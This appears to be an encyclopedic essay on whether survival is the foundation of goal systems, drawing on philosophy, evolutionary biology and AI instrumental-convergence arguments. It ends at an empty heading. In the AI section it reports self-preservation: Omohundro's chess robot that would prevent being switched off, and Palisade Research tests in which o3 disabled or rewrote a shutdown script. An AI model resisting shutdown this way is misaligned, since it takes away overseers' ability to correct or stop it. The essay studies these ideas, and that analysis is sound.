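# Survival as the foundation of a goal system

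## The claim that survival is the one basic goal

Some philosophers, biologists and essayists hold that living things have one basic goal, staying alive, and that every other goal matters only for how it affects that one. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome began their account of motivation with self-preservation, Spinoza did something similar in the seventeenth century, and the novelist Ayn Rand used life as the standard for her ethics in the twentieth. Since Darwin the idea has also had a biological form. The Institute for the Study of Complex Systems calls life "at bottom a survival enterprise" and includes human beings, regardless of what they think they are living for. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay that starts from debates about artificial intelligence, describes self-perpetuation as the final goal of living things and the rest of their behaviour as a means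 to it. In its simplest form the claim is about the continued life of an individual organism, which is what "survival" means below unless the text mentions a species, a gene lineage or an ecosystem.

A woman with five ordinary motives shows how the claim applies. She gets hungry, is curious about things unrelated to her work, gets up at night for a sick child, craves cigarettes, and loves music. Hunger clearly serves survival, because it makes her eat, and people who do not eat die. The craving for cigarettes clearly works against survival, because smoking shortens lives. Curiosity takes more explaining. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of how evolved traits fare in modern surroundings, counts a need for stimulation among the evolved human needs and connects it with exploring, keeping fit and escaping from threats. So a defender of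 the claim can say that a curious person learns sooner where the dangers and the food are.

The child is harder. Caring for it costs the woman sleep and money and sometimes exposes her to danger. A defender may reply that parents get help from their children later and live longer for it, or else that the child's survival counts as well, which enlarges the goal beyond her own life. Music could go either way. It may calm her and bring her friends, or it may keep her up until three every night. (Whether some motives are simply neither is a question of its own.)

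Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin make a similar division in *Evolutionary Values*, part of Principia Cybernetica Web, an online project on evolution and systems. They say that food, safety, sex, curiosity, love and social support feel good because they serve fitness, meaning expected success in passing on genes. They treat greed, jealousy and aggression as inborn urges that can conflict with what humanity now needs to survive.

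A motive is an aid to survival if it raises its holder's chance of staying alive in present conditions, and an obstacle if it lowers that chance. The same motive can be either, depending on the circumstances. Hunger helps a castaway survive, but it can harm a man with heart disease by leading him to overeat at a buffet. The philosopher Stephen Pepper described a drive as a selective system whose standard is its own satisfaction, so that acts are correct or incorrect to the degree that they help satisfy it. A thirsty man's acts, for example, are correct to the degree that they help quench his thirst. Anyone who makes survival the basic goal adds another layer, in which the drives themselves are judged by how well they help keep their holder alive.

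### Final value, instrumental value and goal systems

The claim relies on a distinction between ends and means. A thing has final value when someone wants it, or it is worth having, for its own sake, and instrumental value when the reason is that it leads to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs get met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If each thing is good only because of the next, the questioner must eventually reach something that is good in its own right. This reasoning shows that there is at least one such stopping place, but not that every series of questions ends at the same one.

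Many philosophers say "intrinsic" value where "final" value would be more accurate. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) explains why the two can differ. Intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value belongs to whatever is valuable as an end. Someone may treasure her grandfather's watch for its own sake because it was his, but having belonged to him is not an internal property of the watch. The survival claim is about ends, so "final" is the more accurate term for it.

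Instrumental value comes and goes with belief. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), takes the case of a person who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. If that person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, the wish to give it would vanish and the wish to save her would stay. Yudkowsky puts the difference into the standard formula for expected utility, in which U is the value of an outcome O and P is the probability of that outcome given an act A:

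EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O

Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. If she has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and 30 per cent without it, giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and not giving it 0.3. U assigns no value to penicillin itself. Its value comes entirely from its effect on her chance of survival, so it changes when beliefs about those probabilities change.

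The same formula yields an exact, if crude, version of the survival claim. Give a utility of 1 to every outcome in which the agent is alive at some chosen later date and 0 to every outcome in which she is dead, and let nothing else make any difference. The expected utility of an act is then simply her probability of being alive on that date if she does it:

EU(A) = P(alive | A)

An agent whose one basic goal is survival always picks the safest act. She has no preference between two equally safe acts, even if one is much more enjoyable than the other.

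Real people have far more goals than this. A goal system consists of an agent's goals and the relations between them, such as which goals are means to others and which take priority. Yudkowsky's shopper wants the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket, and wants to go there because it sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, the shopper no longer has that reason to want the keys. A goal is the foundation of such a system if all the other goals get their value from it, and it gets its value from none of them.

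Something can have final value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake, without being the foundation of other values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a list of final goods by the American philosopher William Frankena, which starts with life and goes on to consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, among others. A person who accepts this list agrees that life is valuable for its own sake but denies that the other goods get their worth from it. Hedonists do accept a single foundation, but they take it to be pleasure.

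### Four senses of "foundation"

Someone who calls survival the foundation of human goals may be making any of four claims, each of which could be true even if the other three were false. The historical claim is that our motives arose because they served survival. The psychological claim is that people ultimately want only to survive. The normative claim is that they ought to put survival first. The explanatory claim is that things are good for a living thing only because they help it survive.

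The historical claim, that human motives exist because they helped people survive, could be true even if survival is not what people ultimately want, what they ought to pursue, or the only thing that is good for them. Suppose that people who enjoyed rhythm once worked better together and outlived those who did not, and that every other human motive has a similar history. A woman who puts on a record tonight may still want only the music. She may have no duty to spend her evenings in ways that prolong her life, and the pleasure may be good for her even if it does not help her live longer.

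The psychological claim would hold alone if a drug had wiped out every human desire last year except the desire to stay alive. People would now eat, sleep and see their friends only because doctors recommend it. Natural selection would not have put them in this state. They might act wrongly if they let a stranger drown to avoid a slight risk to their own health, and they might be worse off than before, despite living longer, because they had lost things that were good for them. It is hard to find a writer who holds this claim in its pure form. Anthony Berglas comes near it in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, which is about the goals of intelligent machines. He writes that any agent has "one and only one super goal", to exist, and that our sense of other purposes is an illusion left by evolution. But one of his examples is the apple tree, which has no desires. Freestone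 goes further and doubts that organisms have goals in any strict sense.

A duty to survive requires neither of these. If a god had made human beings last week and had validly commanded them to put survival first, they ought to do so, even though their motives would have no evolutionary past, they would have many desires unrelated to survival or to each other, and what was good for them might be company or pleasure. The claim that people ought to put survival first also has secular defenders. The Principia Cybernetica Web page rejects God's will as a source of values and takes survival "in the most general sense" as the primary value, while conceding that nobody can derive primary values from nature. On this view, if drugs could make everybody perfectly happy now but would lead to a way of life that could not last, people should refuse them.

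The remaining claim is the explanatory one, which can be illustrated by extending an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John is a villain whose health is good for him, though one can deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy, or even call it bad. We can add that John wants conquest, and that his species' motives spread because they won mates, even though they shortened lives somewhat. If recovering from a fever is good for John because it keeps him alive, and everything else that is good for him is good for the same reason, the explanatory claim is true of him. That does not imply that he wants only to live, or that he or anyone else ought to put his survival first. Krude, in a 2025 thesis at Central European University, distinguishes third-person from first-person valuation. The distinction matters here because an observer can describe what benefits an organism without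 describing anything it cares about.

Anyone who argues from one of these claims to another therefore needs a further premise. We cannot infer what a person wants today from a history of selection alone, or what she ought to want solely from what she does want.

### Two senses of "adaptation"

The word "adaptation" can cause a similar confusion between what a trait did for ancestors and what it does now. Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, a commentary on the biologist George Williams's 1966 book, use a definition that separates the two. A trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because selection favoured it for promoting that thing. "Adaptation" therefore refers to a trait's past, while "adaptive" refers to its present and future benefits. Two of Williams's examples show benefits that the definition excludes. Worms improve the soil,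 but only as a side effect of the worm's gut, which is an adaptation for feeding the worm. A flying fish benefits from falling back into the water after its glide, but selection did not produce the fall, because no weightless fish ever competed with it.

Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, add that a trait can be an adaptation without being adaptive. The eye-blink reflex exists because it protected ancestral eyes. They also count the human appendix as an adaptation, although people no longer need to digest cellulose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on adaptationism traces the dispute over how many traits have this kind of history, from the nineteenth century through Stephen Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 critique.

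For motives, it helps to distinguish a "biological adaptation", a trait that exists because it helped ancestors leave descendants, from an "aid to survival", which depends only on present effects. "Aid to survival" is also narrower than Sober and Wilson's "adaptive", which covers reproduction as well. An urge that leads a man to father more children and die younger may be adaptive in their sense, but it hinders his survival.

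The taste for sugar is the standard example of a biological adaptation that has become an obstacle for many people. Yong and colleagues describe the evolved mechanism as a rule to eat food at once if it tastes sweet. The rule served people well where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, but where manufactured sweets are plentiful, it contributes to metabolic and cardiovascular disease. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), a twin study, cites British figures in which only 9 per cent of children and 19 per cent of adults met the recommendation for free sugars, roughly those that people add to food plus those in honey and juice.

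The case also shows the difference between how a motive arose and what it is a motive for. Yudkowsky, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), observes that a person deliberately trying to spread her genes would not eat a cookie unless she were starving. People eat cookies because they want the taste. Yudkowsky takes the essay's title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who say that organisms carry out their inherited adaptations and do not calculate what would maximise fitness.

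Sugar is a popular but imperfect example. The 2023 review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* distinguishes an inborn preference for sweetness from one that people learn from their diet, and reports that the liking for sweetness peaks in childhood and adolescence before it declines. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that ancestral scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. Both points limit how much of today's overeating an inherited preference for sweetness can explain. Still, a single inherited liking that now does harm is enough to show that "selection favoured it" and "it keeps you alive" are different statements.

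### The general argument

With these terms in place, the case for survival as a foundation comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has only one final goal.
2. That goal is to survive.
3. Every other motive bears on survival, as an aid or as an obstacle.
4. Therefore a person should keep or correct every other motive according to its effect on survival.

If the conclusion is right, the woman with five motives should go on eating and exploring, give up cigarettes, and reconsider how late she stays up with her records. What she should do about the child depends on whose survival the second premise refers to.

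The first premise matters more than its length suggests. If music also had final value for her, she could have a reason to keep a musical habit that made her slightly less safe, so the habit's effect on survival would no longer settle whether to keep it. The third premise is needed because she would have no guidance about a motive that had no effect on survival. The conclusion is about what a person should do, so it matters how the first two premises are meant. If they are about what she ought to aim at, the conclusion follows fairly directly, given that people ought to fit their means to their ends. If they are only about what she actually wants, it follows at most that she should correct her motives for as long as she wants it. If they are about what her ancestors' motives achieved, she needs a further reason to let that guide her. If they are about what is good for her, the argument also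 needs the premise that she ought to pursue her own good, which many people would dispute in John's case.

Premise 1 depends on whether reason, or the bare fact of being an agent, commits anyone to one particular final goal. Premise 2 depends on whose survival is meant and on whether any of the following can make it the goal: the need to be alive in order to do anything else, natural selection, the Stoic and Spinozist accounts of self-preservation, or Rand's argument about life. Premise 3 fails if even one motive has no effect on its holder's chance of survival. The conclusion gives definite guidance only if people who disagree about whose survival is basic can find a test that does not already favour one of their answers.

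## The argument that nothing else can be pursued without surviving

Nobody can learn the piano, raise a child or finish a novel after dying. The plainest argument for making survival the basic goal starts from this fact, and Freestone gives a bold version of it that he applies to bacteria, people and computer programs alike. By self-perpetuation he means that an organism's body keeps going during its lifetime, and that its genes do over the long run. His reasoning has five steps:

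1. Anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears.
2. A thing that has disappeared cannot pursue any goal.
3. So a thing must perpetuate itself in order to pursue any other goal.
4. It can perpetuate itself without pursuing any other goal.
5. Therefore self-perpetuation is the final goal, and every other goal is a means to it.

His main example is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which has glowing bacteria living in a light organ on its underside. The glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. The bacteria light up only when a chemical signal they all release becomes concentrated enough. This happens inside the squid but not in open water, where glowing would expose them. The bacteria glow because glowing keeps them fed and gets their genes copied, so Freestone thinks it would be absurd to treat their survival as a by-product of the glowing.

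### A tautology, and sex without offspring

Freestone concedes that his starting point is "tautological", and adds that it is hard to deny. It is a tautology only if "perpetuate itself" just means "last". The claim is then that things that do not last do not last, which is true however anything behaves. If the phrase means working to keep oneself going, the claim has some content but is false of many things, such as a granite boulder, which does nothing to maintain itself and outlasts the animals around it.

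Organisms are different because they have to take in energy and repair themselves, but they only have to survive long enough to achieve their other goals. Freestone makes the stronger claim that an organism that does not put survival above everything else will be gone before it can achieve anything else. But a climber who cares more about summits than about safety may reach forty of them before a fall kills her. Freestone himself mentions parasites so virulent that they wipe out their hosts and themselves, and he accepts that an AI could put its resources into a doomed activity and then stop working.

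A reader of the essay also objected that many people want sex but not children, so an intelligent creature can clearly be sidetracked from reproducing. Freestone agreed that people can separate sex from reproduction, but said that if enough of them did, "we will assuredly start to disappear".

That is probably right about the population, but the objection was about what individual people want. A country full of couples who use contraception for forty years would shrink, but that does not show that any of them secretly want children. The reply also shifts from the couple's survival to the population's. Being childless does not endanger the couple, and may make their lives easier. It only stops their genes from continuing, so the example counts against the claim that everyone's basic goal is to pass on genes, but hardly against the claim that it is to stay alive.

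### From precondition to final goal

Even if the first four steps are true of human beings, the conclusion does not follow. If a woman wants to hear music and has to be alive to hear it, then staying alive is a means to hearing it, and her life has instrumental value. Freestone needs to show the opposite, that she listens to music for the sake of staying alive, and nothing in the steps supports that.

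The same form of argument would also prove too much. People must breathe in order to survive, so if whatever we need for every other goal were our final goal, breathing would have a better claim to the title than survival. Oxygen would have a better claim still. (People also depend on ecosystems, which raises the question of whose survival matters, and a later section deals with it.)

In his fourth step, Freestone tries to break the symmetry by arguing that survival can exist without the other goals, but they cannot exist without it. This dependence does not show that the other goals are pursued for the sake of survival. Foundations can be laid without a house, and a house cannot be built without foundations, but a builder still lays them for the sake of the house.

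A defender could make the weaker claim that survival comes first in practice because it is the one means everybody needs, whatever they want. This claim is more interesting, and writers on artificial intelligence have worked it out in some detail.

### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of them is self-protection. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. Any act that lets this happen therefore scores very badly by the robot's own standard, and a robot that picks the best-scoring acts will try to prevent it, even if nobody has built in a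 fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends the reasoning to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including animals, companies and committees, whether or not it evolved.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the argument more carefully. If an agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, then in many scenarios it can make success more likely by still being around, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom adds that humans usually seem to place some final value on their own survival, but an artificial agent might place none on it and still have reason to protect itself. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, makes the same point about current AI systems, saying that staying switched on matters because it helps to finish the task, not because life is desirable in itself.

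Freestone agrees with Omohundro and Bostrom that a highly competent AI would protect itself, but he calls their reasoning "backwards". They start with a programmed goal and derive self-preservation from it. Freestone thinks that nothing can pursue a task competently until it is already good at keeping itself going, and that things pursue only the tasks that help them do so. He infers that people are safe from rogue AI as long as the work they give it is unconnected to its survival or reproduction, whereas Omohundro thinks almost any work would create the danger.

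A little evidence comes from tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, which Chin describes. Models had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Staying on helped the model solve the problems, but solving them did not help it survive, so the result fits Omohundro's direction better than Freestone's. It is not decisive, because the researchers set up the situation to provoke such behaviour, and Freestone could answer that training works like selection, by keeping whatever finishes its tasks.

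The two positions are easier to tell apart if the chess robot must choose between playing a thousand good games before being scrapped and staying safe in a cupboard forever without chess. It should choose the games if survival is only a means to chess, and the cupboard if survival is its final goal. The precondition argument gives no reason to expect it to choose the cupboard. Freestone's case for expecting that choice is a separate argument about what natural selection favours, based on the squid and its bacteria.

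### How much survival is worth to a goal

If survival is a means, its value depends on how much difference it makes. For a given goal, that is the degree to which the agent can expect to attain the goal if it lives, minus the degree to which it can expect to attain the goal if it dies:

value of surviving = E(attainment | agent lives) − E(attainment | agent dies)

For a goal that is either met or not, expected attainment is the probability that it is met. This treats promoting a goal as making it more likely to be met, which philosophers dispute. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that Bostrom's argument needs some account of what it means to promote a goal. The probabilistic account is the simplest to calculate with.

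Suppose a parent's only goal is that her child gets an education, and the chance of this is 0.9 if she lives. If she dies, her life insurance will pay the fees, but nobody will help with homework or argue with the school, and the chance is 0.7. Surviving therefore raises the chance by 0.2.

Now somebody offers her a better-paid job that carries a 10 per cent risk of death. Suppose that her present job carries none, and that the extra money would raise the child's chance by some amount x if she survives. Taking the job gives the child an overall chance of

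0.9 × (0.9 + x) + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88 + 0.9x

Staying put gives 0.9. The dangerous job is better if 0.9x is more than 0.02, so x must be above about 0.022. An improvement from 90 per cent to 92.5 per cent would justify a one in ten risk of being killed. In general, a risk r is worth taking if x is greater than r/(1 − r) times the value of surviving. If the job made the education certain for as long as she lived, she could accept any risk of death below one in three.

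A parent who cared only about staying alive would refuse a dangerous job whatever it paid. So treating survival as a means and treating it as the final goal lead to different choices in an ordinary decision.

Most parents would hesitate much longer than this one because they have other goals. Our parent might also want to attend the graduation, which she can't do if she dies. She may have a sister who relies on her, a garden to finish and, as Bostrom says of people generally, a wish to live for its own sake. Each goal adds to the value of her survival, depending on how much surviving improves its chances and how much she cares about it. Survival can therefore matter enormously to someone without being the source of everything else that matters to her. The same reasoning explains why the chess robot is such a persuasive example. Its goal is to play chess itself, which it can't do once it is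 switched off. If it only wanted good chess to exist in the world, other players could achieve that without it.

For some goals the difference disappears or becomes negative. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Chance if the agent lives | Chance if the agent dies | Value of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pianist wants to perform a concerto next spring | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
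| A parent with life insurance wants her child educated | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A donor who has paid in the whole endowment wants a scholarship to continue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A captured courier wants the names she knows to stay secret | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| A machine has the goal of being switched off | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Omohundro calls goals like the machine's "perverse" and says they are not relevant to most real systems. That may be true of machines, but the donor and the courier have ordinary human goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case similar in structure to the courier's. Two AIs have the same goal, and the weaker one may conclude that it should destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control.

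In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro observes that a system can protect its goal by replicating itself or by creating other agents to pursue it, which makes losing any one copy matter less. He expects each copy to go on protecting itself to some extent, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom thinks that for software that can easily duplicate itself or change bodies, keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than preserving any particular body. People can't copy themselves, but a scientist with good students can die knowing that the research will continue, and her survival matters less to the research than it did before she trained them.

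### When nobody knows what the goal is

All these calculations start from a known goal, but Bostrom claims that we can expect an agent to protect itself without knowing much about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim with decision theory and finds much less support for it than Bostrom does.

Gallow begins by distinguishing between what would be useful for an agent to have and what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, even if surviving has positive value for an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent should do whatever it takes to survive.

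Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by a function D, which gives every possible world W a number for how well it satisfies them. Because we don't know these numbers, he treats them as random and makes three assumptions about them. The expected number is the same for every world. Each world's number is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. And we can't learn anything about the numbers for some worlds from the numbers for others.

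Sia is rational, so she prefers act A to act B if its expected utility is higher. The difference between the two is

Σ (P(W | A) − P(W | B)) × D(W), summed over all worlds

Under Gallow's conditions, this sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The random numbers are symmetric around a shared average, the average cancels out, and a sum of independent symmetric quantities is also symmetric. So Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, even if one keeps her alive and the other kills her. Similarly, if we had no idea what the parent wanted, we would have no more reason to think survival was worth 0.2 to her goal than −0.2.

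Sia's choices are still partly predictable. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow does not think this favours survival, since a novel and disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict by staying in it. He also finds that in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. When she faces a series of decisions, she tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later.

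This last tendency can look a lot like a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can either die now or live and pick one of nine other outcomes, each certain. If her desires for all ten outcomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the probability that death is her favourite is only one in ten. She will probably choose to live, simply because nine of the ten outcomes require it.

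But the option that leaves more choices open is not always the safer one. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, and so on. Only one of her possible plans begins with the safe option, and the rest begin with a round of roulette. Other things being equal, she is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger.

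How far this damages Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments depends on whether it is reasonable to treat goals as random. Gallow takes that assumption from his opponents, who hold that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and he mentions the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. The goals in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples are also far from random. Playing chess and calculating the digits of pi are long jobs that need somebody to do them, and surviving usually has positive value for jobs like that, so Gallow's result does not show that a chess robot would let people unplug it. The result shows that having a goal, with nothing known about its content, gives no general reason to expect an agent to choose life over death. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive the importance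 of survival merely from the fact that people pursue things.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges another item on Bostrom's list, the one Gallow found most plausible. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, it is harder to defend the importance of survival as Bostrom does, by appealing to the survival of an agent's goal in whatever body or copy carries it. But their argument is about keeping one's goals, and a person can have good reason to stay alive for the sake of a goal today even if nothing obliges her to keep it tomorrow.

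Human desires are not a random sample of possible desires. We know a lot about what people want, and much of it, such as eating, company and seeing their children grow up, requires them to be alive. The usual explanation is natural selection.

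## The argument from natural selection

Every ancestor of everyone now alive lived long enough to have a child. Individuals that were careless around dangers such as cliffs, snakes and rotten meat were less likely to do so. It would therefore be odd if people today had inherited no concern for staying alive. Unlike the precondition argument, natural selection gives a reason to expect survival to shape what living things want, whatever else they want.

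Heylighen (2026) gives the strongest recent version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Much of the paper is about artificial intelligence, and Heylighen uses the biology to argue that language models have no goals of their own, since they do nothing to keep themselves going. The biological argument, which does not depend on that conclusion, starts by contrasting living and lifeless things. A ball pushed away does not come back, and a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal will walk a long way to a water hole and a plant in dry soil will send its roots deeper.

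Heylighen traces the difference to what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". A cell constantly makes the proteins and membranes it is made of, and if it stops, it dies. To continue, it has to take in food and energy and get rid of waste, and many things can interrupt this process. A flame also lasts only while fuel flows through it, but it does nothing to obtain that fuel. In organisms, Heylighen says, evolution has turned this outside push into an inner drive to maintain, repair and reproduce the system. Whatever helps this process is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad, and he takes this distinction to be the origin of value.

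An animal cannot learn to avoid poisonous berries if eating them is fatal. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, proposed that organisms carry "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting harmful behavior before it kills. Without such a mechanism, animals that eat poisonous berries die, and over generations those prone to eating them disappear. With one, the berry tastes bitter, so the animal spits it out and survives.

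The oldest selectors are simple. A cell's membrane lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out, and a swimming bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. Later selectors anticipate harm earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while an animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine walking into it avoids the pain altogether. For humans, Heylighen also lists learned associations, beliefs, social norms and conscious reflection. Selectors can fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But animals that kept making the same mistake left fewer descendants, and evolution added selectors that compensated for the crude early ones.

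This theory helps a defender of the survival claim because it explains why the woman with five motives gets hungry, explores and gets up for her child, and it makes these different motives look like tools for one job. Heylighen and two colleagues had already drawn an ethical conclusion from the same biology in their 1993 page on values for Principia Cybernetica Web. They argued that selection has an implicit value, the maximisation of survival or fitness, and that people can derive their personal and social values from it. They also answered the complaint that survival is a dull thing to live for, arguing that it requires continual growth because competitors keep improving and anything that stops innovating eventually loses. In their view, the ultimate good therefore becomes the continuation of evolution itself.

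The argument is that natural selection shaped human motives, that it shaped them for survival, and that we therefore ought to pursue survival. Few biologists would dispute the first claim, but the second is much less accurate.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection happens when some variants of a gene leave more copies than others. Survival usually helps, since an animal must live long enough to breed, but it matters only insofar as it leads to more copies. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an organism with steel skin. If the skin lowered the organism's reproductive capacity by 1 per cent, selection would act against the skin, however well it protected the organism.

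Selection can even favour a gene that kills its carrier. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper, both measured in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is easy to misunderstand, because all human beings share nearly all their genes. Yudkowsky points out that even chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of ours. What matters is the variants on which members of a species differ. If a woman carries a rare variant, there is a one in two chance that her sister inherited the same variant from the same parent, so r for full siblings is 0.5.

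Now suppose that a rare gene leads its carrier to drown while saving three siblings from a flood, and that all four could expect the same number of children. Counting each life as one unit, the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 > 1

Each such death destroys one copy of the gene and saves one and a half on average. The gene will therefore tend to spread, although everyone who acts on it dies. With two siblings, the gain and the loss would be equal. First cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so the carrier would have to save at least nine of them for the gene to tend to spread.

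A woman of seventy will have no more children, so if she no longer helps her family to raise any, her death does not reduce the number of copies of her genes that are passed on. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that consciously cared only about inclusive fitness. A grandmother among them would look after her grandchildren until she became too ill to be worth feeding, and would then kill herself. She would be following the standard of natural selection exactly, but her basic goal would not be to survive.

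A defender can replace survival with fitness. Principia Cybernetica does this once it takes reproduction into account, and Heylighen speaks of survival, growth and reproduction together. The change makes the argument more accurate as biology, but its conclusion is then no longer about staying alive. A man who lives to ninety-five with no children and no relatives to help has survived very well but has completely failed in terms of fitness.

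### Living longer or leaving more offspring

Some animals cannot both breed and survive. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they swim upriver to spawn, and they die soon after spawning. In several species of antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, the males mate frantically for a few weeks when they are less than a year old, and then they all die because stress hormones wreck their immune systems. A male that didn't mate might live longer, but he would have no descendants to inherit the trait that kept him alive.

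In most species the conflict is slower. Gems (2014), in *Evolution of sexually dimorphic longevity in humans*, explains ageing as a result of it. Wild mice almost never reach the age of three, so selection does not remove a mutation that harms them only after that age. A gene can even spread because it helps its carrier early in life, despite causing illness later. Gems thinks male hormones work this way. They build the muscle that once helped young men compete for mates, but also promote prostate disease in old age.

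If that is right, men without testes should live longer. Min, Lee and Park (2012), in *The lifespan of Korean eunuchs*, tested this with records of the Chosun dynasty's royal court. Its eunuchs had lost their testes as boys, in accidents or through an operation meant to get them into the palace. They could marry and adopt castrated boys, so they left family trees. The surviving genealogy lists 385 eunuchs, and the researchers established the lifespans of 81. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), they checked the dates against other documents, including the dynasty's official annals. They compared the eunuchs with men from three ordinary families of similar rank in the same period.

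The eunuchs lived for 70.0 years on average, 14.4 to 19.1 years longer than the men in the other families. Palace comforts probably do not explain it, because, as an article in The Conversation notes, the kings lived to an average of only 47 and other royal men to 45. Gems set the result beside two earlier comparisons:

| Castrated men | Their average lifespan | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
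| 81 Korean court eunuchs | 70.0 years | Men of similar rank, 50.9 to 55.6 years | 14.4 to 19.1 years |
| 297 mentally disabled men in the United States | 70.7 years | 735 intact men matched for age, 64.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 50 Italian castrato singers | 65.5 years | Intact male singers, 64.3 years | 1.2 years, not statistically significant |

Gems wrote that the Korean study appeared to have settled the matter, but that was premature. Nobody chose at random which boys to castrate, and the eunuchs' lives differed from other men's in many ways. The average also covers only the 81 men whose dates survive, leaving out nearly four fifths of those in the genealogy. Fight Aging!'s blog post *Eunuchs as a Poor Way to Study the Influence of Male Hormones* suggests that these 81 may have been the more active or privileged ones, and a reader added that anybody who survived the operation must have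 been unusually tough. Three of the 81 supposedly reached 100, a rate at least 130 times that of modern Japan. Castration may explain this, but some of the dates may also be wrong. Min suspected errors at first and rechecked the data, according to a University of Queensland news page. Le Bourg (2016), in *No Ground for Advocating that Korean Eunuchs Lived Longer than Intact Men*, rejected the finding.

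Zoos offer better evidence because animals that cannot breed live there in the same conditions as animals that can. The Max Planck Society's press release *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* (2025) describes a study that combined zoo and aquarium records for 117 species with 71 published studies. Blocking reproduction lengthened life by about 10 per cent on average. Females lived longer with several methods, probably because they avoided the strain of pregnancy and suckling. Males lived longer only after castration, not after vasectomy, which doesn't change their hormones, and castrated males died less often from fighting and taking risks. The study's human evidence is weaker. Women who have had sterilising surgery for benign conditions live about 1 per cent shorter lives than comparable women, and according to the release, historians' sources on the Korean eunuchs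 may be inaccurate.

Not every comparison shows a conflict between reproduction and survival. *Reduced costs of reproduction in females*, an analysis of 118,911 people, found that having more children was associated with a shorter life after age 55 in women but not in men. Cattelan and Valenzano (2026), in *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, studied naturally short-lived male killifish and found that those which fertilised more eggs when young also lived longer. They think some fish are in better condition and so do well at both. Sterility does not always lengthen life. *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging* describes experiments on the worm *C. elegans* in which removing the cells that become eggs and sperm lengthened life, but removing the whole gonad did not.

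So reproduction does not shorten every life, and anyone who cites the Korean figures should do so cautiously. The objection doesn't need them, because the salmon and the antechinus already show that selection sometimes favours an early death. But if the figures are correct, a father who thinks that only his son's survival matters has a strong reason to have the healthy boy castrated. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, for reasons to do with the life the boy would miss, however many years he gained.

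### Contraception and inherited responses

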